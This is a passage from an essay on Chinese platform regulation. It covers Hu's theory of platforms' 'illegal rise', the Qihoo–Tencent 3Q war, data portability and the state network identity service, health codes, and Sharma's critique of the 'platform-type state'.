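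Weibo's users gained only limited portability. The right to transfer information was a late addition, and Duan and colleagues (2021), in *聚光灯下的新篇章*, another commentary from the same law firm, list it among the features that the final version emphasised. Article 45 lets people ask a company to send their personal information to another company, subject to conditions set by the internet regulator. An author could use it to request at least some posts from Weibo, but it does not clearly cover every post as a creative work, or allow Toutiao to take posts without Weibo's cooperation.

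The important change for preinstalled apps came from an official notice, separate from the 2021 law, that has required phone makers since January 2023 to let owners uninstall all preinstalled apps except those for basic functions. Samsung's customers could now rely on that rule instead of jailbreaking their phones. Draft rules of April 2021 had extended data protection duties to phone makers and the apps they preinstall, according to a commentary by Duan and colleagues, *简评《移动互联网应用程序个人信息保护暂行规定》*, but protecting the data an app collects does not let the owner remove the app.

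The ad-blocker case would probably come out the same way. Someone who blocks an advertisement is refusing to watch it, not refusing to share personal information, so Article 16 gives them little help if the site will not play the video.

Users exercise most of these new rights through the company, by asking it to delete or transfer something or by pressing a switch it has built. In Hu's terms, they can adjust more of the architecture, but mostly with controls that the company provides. His scale does not quite capture this arrangement, because it covers whether the company permits a change but not whether the law obliges it to.

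The rights may also be weaker in practice than in the statute. Luo Chenxin's review of notice and consent under the new law, *《个人信息保护法》背景下告知同意规则的检视与改进* (2023), concludes that the practical difficulties had not improved and that companies still had the advantage over individuals. Luo recommends stronger administrative supervision and building protection into the design of products, which is close to what Hu wanted. The authorities have also kept working on notices. A national standard, *Implementation guidelines for notices and consent in personal information processing* (2023), took effect that December.

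## Firms, courts and the state in China

By the time the 2021 law took effect, China's platforms had spent years collecting the posts and records it covers. Hu considers this order typical, with firms building a business first and the law later settling what they may keep. He calls this pattern "illegal rise" (非法兴起), a term from an essay he published in 2016.

### Illegal rise

A firm first draws in resources that it has no licence for or that nobody clearly owns. It then turns social relations into productive ones, for instance by selling advertising alongside a conversation among friends. Finally, as Hu puts it in his article on architecture, it demands that these relations become legal ones. Sharma notes that the 2024 book describes the early phase as "primitive accumulation", Marx's term for the seizures that gave capitalism its starting capital, and says the firms then successfully lobbied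 the legal system to ratify what they had built.

Hu's clearest example is film and music. In his 2019 article on platforms, he observes that the big companies have become like the competitors they destroyed ten years earlier. They now hold large licensed catalogues, so they want strong copyright, and they have better tools for catching pirates than the old rights holders had. Pirates have had to switch from "deep links", which play a video from someone else's site, to software that strips out the advertisements.

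Hu also writes that the state usually lets firms and investors try something new, waits a year or two until a few large companies dominate, and then writes rules on standards, entry and conduct. Ride-hailing fits this pattern well, since companies began offering rides in private cars in 2014 and national rules made the business legal in 2016. Peer-to-peer lending, in which websites matched savers with borrowers, began in much the same way, but the government had closed the last of these sites by the end of 2020.

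Hu could explain the difference with the second half of his argument in *Phase Transformation*, which says that once the old property rules have given way, the law draws new boundaries to suit the new form of production. On this view, the lenders never established a form of production worth protecting. But the explanation is useful only if someone can tell beforehand which businesses will qualify, because otherwise "illegal rise" only describes the companies that survived.

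### The 3Q war

The best-known fight over these boundaries was between Qihoo 360, a maker of free security software, and Tencent, the owner of the messaging program QQ. In autumn 2010 Qihoo released a tool that blocked QQ's advertisements and let people switch off some of its features. On 3 November Tencent announced that QQ would stop running on any computer with Qihoo's software installed. Millions of people had to choose between the two until the government intervened and the companies made their programs compatible again.

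Tencent sued Qihoo for unfair competition and won 5 million yuan, an award that the Supreme People's Court upheld in February 2014. The court regarded a free service funded by advertising as a legitimate business that Qihoo had no right to disrupt. Qihoo sued Tencent for abusing a dominant position and lost its final appeal that October. The judges accepted that QQ had more than 80 per cent of the market for instant messaging in mainland China, but thought that rivals could still enter it easily. Tencent therefore acquired no duty under antitrust law to serve Qihoo's customers.

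Hu says competition between whole platforms began with this dispute. Before it, internet firms had mostly competed for scattered resources. He notes that public pressure afterwards led Tencent to open its services to outside developers. This openness was limited, because a company that opens up in this way rents out its data and basic services, and everyone who uses them must follow its rules.

Courts then applied unfair competition law very widely, relying on the statute's general clause on honest dealing and coming to treat companies in different businesses as competitors. Hu reports that most awards around 2012 were only about 400,000 yuan, because later judges copied the first ones. Tencent's award of 5 million yuan was a large exception. Taking a rival's content could be worth far more, so a lawsuit mainly brought publicity. Platforms therefore built their own barriers by signing exclusive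 contracts, offering fewer connections to outside software, and making it harder for people to move their data in bulk.

Hu doesn't think higher damages would lead platforms to relax their controls. He argues that stronger property rights also concentrate resources and data in a few firms, which locks in producers and consumers. Platforms end up closed either way, by technical means if remedies are weak and by law if they are strong, so he concludes that a legal framework built to protect property cannot solve the problem.

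### Property in things and property in the space

In *數字經濟中的兩種財產權* ("Two Types of Property Right in the Digital Economy"), Hu (2021) distinguishes property in single elements, such as a set of data, from property in the architecture that puts them to use. Scholars had focused on property in elements because official policy had begun to promote data as a resource. Hu thinks property in architecture has done more for the digital economy, and that courts protected it in response to a new way of producing.

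Maimai, a professional networking app, took more information about Weibo's users than its agreement with Weibo allowed. A Beijing court ruled against Maimai in 2016, holding that an outside company needs the platform's permission as well as the users'. Weibo had not written its users' profiles and did not have to prove that it owned them. It could still stop other companies from taking them, even with the users' consent, because the court was protecting the business in which the profiles circulated.

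Hu later adds that a video can circulate and inspire parodies on a platform as long as it stays there. Copyright in the individual video then matters less than control of the platform.

Zhang Haoran (2025), in *计算机信息系统作为财产的私法保护* ("Private-Law Protection of Computer Information Systems as Property"), starts from a diagnosis similar to Hu's but welcomes the result. Because firms now need control over the whole system in which their means of production operate, and not just over single means of production as before, Zhang would treat a computer system's hardware, applications and network as one "thing" under property law. The owner could keep intruders out of a restricted system, but would have to tolerate ordinary visits to a public one. Zhang also thinks lawmakers would then not have to create a right for every new digital object. Hu would probably accept the description, but he worries that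 both kinds of property burden everyone else. Zhang's duty of tolerance covers only visits to a platform, which is much less than a right to leave it with one's data.

China revised its Anti-Unfair Competition Law in June 2025, effective that October. The revision keeps a 2017 article that forbids companies from interfering with one another's online services or maliciously making their own incompatible. Either side in the 3Q war could cite that article today. The revised law also forbids using improper means, such as fraud, coercion, or getting around technical controls, to take or use data that another business lawfully holds, where this harms that business and disrupts competition.

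This comes close to giving the business property rights in its architecture. The business only has to hold the data lawfully, and breaking through its technical barriers is one way to break the law. Platforms therefore benefit from putting more data behind barriers, where a competitor's copying is easier to condemn. The ban on malicious incompatibility restrains only the worst forms of exclusion.

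Users appear in these cases mainly as something the companies are fighting over. In *基本权利功能视野下平台经济不正当竞争认定范式重塑*, an article on how judges identify unfair competition between platforms, Zhang Zhanjiang (2025) argues that the usual weighing of interests is too abstract and can restrict competitors too much or neglect consumers' freedom to decide. Zhang would have judges first identify whose basic rights are at stake and then decide whether anyone has infringed them. If so, judges would have to ensure enough protection for those whose rights were infringed before asking whether a restriction on business goes too far. This test would give more weight to the people who chose to install Qihoo's tool.

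### Opening the platforms

Hu doubts that antitrust law can restrain platforms. He argues that a platform serves many linked markets, so it is hard to say which one it dominates, and that breaking it up would not change how the business works. In 2019 he also thought the Chinese authorities were unwilling to act, since they wanted strong digital companies to compete internationally and had allowed mergers such as Didi's with Uber's Chinese business. He thought accusations of abuse of dominance were unlikely to succeed in China.

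That prediction failed in April 2021, when China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for forbidding merchants to sell on rival sites. Ding Guofeng's article on such "choose one of two" demands, *双重身份属性下双边平台"二选一"行为的反垄断规制* (2024), traces them to the 3Q war. Ding agrees that antitrust law has dealt with them badly, and blames this on a failure to see that a platform both sells a service and manages the market in which others trade. But Ding would keep using antitrust law, adapted to this double role.

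Hu's structural point holds up better than his forecast. Alibaba was fined for its exclusive terms, but a merchant who is free to open a second shop elsewhere must still build a reputation there from nothing. The fine also did not open one platform to another. Chen Bing and Lin Siyu (2022), in *数字经济领域数据要素优化配置的法治进路*, an article on using law to allocate data better, describe companies building "walled gardens" by blocking one another, including WeChat's blocking of a social app owned by ByteDance. As Hu would expect, an official instruction began to change this. In September 2021 the industry ministry told the companies to stop blocking one another's links, and WeChat began to let people open outside links in private chats.

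Opening a link is only a small part of what Hu means by interconnection (互联互通). Hu wants workers and developers to be able to change platforms without unfair contract terms holding them back, and users to be able to take their data along. He distinguishes four kinds of data from which such a scheme might start:

- what people post in public
- the traces that a system records automatically
- what a company infers from the posts and traces
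- basic details of identity

The companies would also need common formats and technical connections, which Hu expects the largest of them to design first. He admits that moving more data creates security risks, since nobody can guarantee that every recipient's servers are safe. Chen and Lin add that unsettled questions about who owns the data and how to share the gains are obstacles. These questions matter most for inferred data, since a driver's score, for example, also depends on other drivers' records.

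In 2019 Hu described his programme as deregulation. Users would hold the data, the state would relax its control over licences for services such as payment, and platforms would compete to keep their customers. He counted proof of identity among the basic services that private firms could provide, and said that none of these services was a natural monopoly. Sharma reports that in the 2024 book Hu instead wants the state to provide a single digital identity for everyone.

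### A state-provided identity

The proposal targets the account, the first part of account–data–score. As long as the platform issues the account, a person who leaves has to start again elsewhere without an established identity or record. If the state verified people's identities, a driver could join a second company already identified, and records from the first could follow under the same identity. Platforms would lose one reason for keeping people in, and the state would guarantee that labour and data can move between them.

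China's national network identity service allows a partial comparison. In May 2025 six authorities, led by the Ministry of Public Security, issued rules for the service, which took effect that July. People who choose to register receive a "network number", a string of letters and digits that stands for their identity without revealing it, and a matching electronic certificate. If someone proves their identity this way, a platform may not also demand their name and ID number, unless a law requires it or the person agrees.

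Platforms would then no longer need to store a copy of every user's identity details. But the number carries no ratings or work history, and the rules don't require one company to accept records from another. A Didi driver who used it to join a competitor would have fewer details to enter but would still start without a score. The service therefore can't show whether Hu's full proposal would work. It does show that a state can take over identification while platforms keep the data and scores that make it hard for people to switch.

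The reasons given for such systems also differ from Hu's. In *数字社会身份管理的现状、问题及对策* (2024), published in the Chinese engineering policy journal *中国工程科学*, Yu Rui, Deng Chen, Zhao Yang and colleagues recommend combining central identity management with distributed checking. They present identity as a foundation of national, social and personal security, and are not mainly concerned with movement between employers.

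### The platform-type state

Hu expects the state to adopt an architecture as well as regulate architectures, and so become what he calls a "platform-type state" (平台型国家). Such a state reorganises the country as a single administrative platform with several tiers, and pools data in a way that strengthens the central government. It also tries to prevent offences instead of punishing people severely afterwards, much as mature platforms spend money on avoiding disputes.

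The health codes of the Covid-19 pandemic come close to this description. In *Governing with health code*, Sun and Wang (2022) treat the system as a new social infrastructure that helped standardise China's data networks. A person's phone showed a green, yellow or red code, and the colour determined whether they could enter a building or board a train. The system used an account, data and a score to control physical movement before anyone had broken a rule.

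In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the health codes red for more than a thousand customers of failing rural banks, many of whom wanted to travel to the city and demand their savings. The red codes had nothing to do with the customers' health, but they could keep protesters away just as they kept infected people at home. The authorities later disciplined the officials responsible.

New rules on selling food by livestream are a test of the claim about prevention in an ordinary market. Lu (2026), in *Regulating the Regulators*, describes how food safety regulation moved in this direction. The Food Safety Law of 2009 left licensing and inspection to government agencies. Its 2015 revision required platforms to check sellers' licences and report violations. The latest rules, in force since 20 March 2026, require a platform to check sellers' qualifications and update the files twice a year,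 train new hosts, and monitor sales as they happen. A platform that detects a violation must stop the sale, report the violation, and impose a penalty ranging from a warning to a permanent ban.

Much of this is prevention as Hu describes it. Government inspectors visit a sample of businesses, whereas a platform's software can monitor all of them continuously. But prevention here has added the platform's penalties to the government's, and the platform's monitoring records can serve as evidence when the government wants to punish a seller too. One of the platform's penalties is to send the seller fewer viewers, so it helps enforce the law with the same control over traffic that it normally uses to make money.

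The state leaves the platform in charge of the architecture and gives it public tasks, an arrangement that Hu calls subcontracting in *Dynamics in Chinese Digital Commons*. Lu objects that the law classes these tasks as the company's own responsibility. A seller banned by a platform has only the protection of contract law, which is weaker than the right to demand reasons and have a court review the decision when a government agency imposes the ban. Lu would require platforms to give reasons and offer an internal review, and cites the European Union's Digital Services Act as evidence that such safeguards need not slow enforcement.

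The rules may also work against interconnection. Hu argued in 2019 that a large platform can meet heavy duties to check and monitor, while a small one may give up and move its business onto the large one. If he is right, there will be fewer platforms to connect as the state relies more on them for prevention.

### Sharma's objections

A liberal critic who shares Lessig's concern for citizens' rights would object to the surveillance. Sharma thinks Hu has anticipated this objection with his account of prevention, and that people in China may care more about the security the state provides than about its possible tyranny. Sharma is too lenient on Hu here, because prevention explains why a state wants to watch people who have done nothing wrong but doesn't show that it should.

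Sharma's own objections start from Hu's premises. A single identity would free people and data only if the state running it had no interests of its own, and Hu acknowledges that it has some. Sharma expects the state to put political legitimacy and security ahead of economic movement.

Hu's framework requires the state to gain from circulation, but not to be disinterested. China's government wants the digital economy to grow, so it has a motive to open closed platforms, and in 2021 it made them open their links. But Hu's own evidence often supports Sharma. He reports that regulators tend to issue few licences, which may bring monopoly, rather than many, which may bring disorder, because they value social order more. The Zhengzhou officials made a similar choice about the movement of people.

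The second objection is that a unified identity would be the purest enclosure of all, rather than a way out of the platforms' enclosures, which Hu compares to feudal estates. Hu has a better reply to this one. Most of Didi's power comes from holding the account, the data and the score together, so a state that only confirmed identities would have much less. In 2025 Hu even allowed for people to choose among several providers of basic identity services. That would meet much of the objection, but it is hard to reconcile with a single identity for everyone. The reply also depends on keeping the three separate, whereas a platform-type state pools data. Residents also cannot register with another state the way drivers who dislike Didi can try another company.

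Finally, Sharma argues that Hu accuses capital of extracting value but gives the state only the role of keeping order, although the state now seeks value from data too. China designated data a factor of production in 2020, alongside land, labour and capital. In December 2022, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the "Data Twenty Measures", a policy that Sharma says built tradable property rights around data.

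That goes further than existing law. Liu Wenjie (2023), in *数据产权的法律表达* ("The Legal Expression of Property Rights in Data"), reads the policy's types of right mainly as descriptions of how people produce and use data, and lawyers still have to turn these into legal rights. Shi Jianzhong (2025), in *数据分层确权的法理构造*, an article on assigning data rights in layers, finds that much of the data still does not circulate because sharing it brings high risks and low returns. But Sharma's argument doesn't require the market to work well. The policy proposes exploring charges for public data that industry uses, and a government that charges for data has a commercial interest in collecting more.

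Hu does not defend this policy's emphasis on property. He thinks that data gain value by moving, that fixed rights would slow them down, and that people benefit more from chances to trade than from a dividend. His theory can therefore be used to criticise what the state does with data. Anyone applying it would have to ask who gains when a city sells access to its residents' travel records, the same question it raises about Didi.
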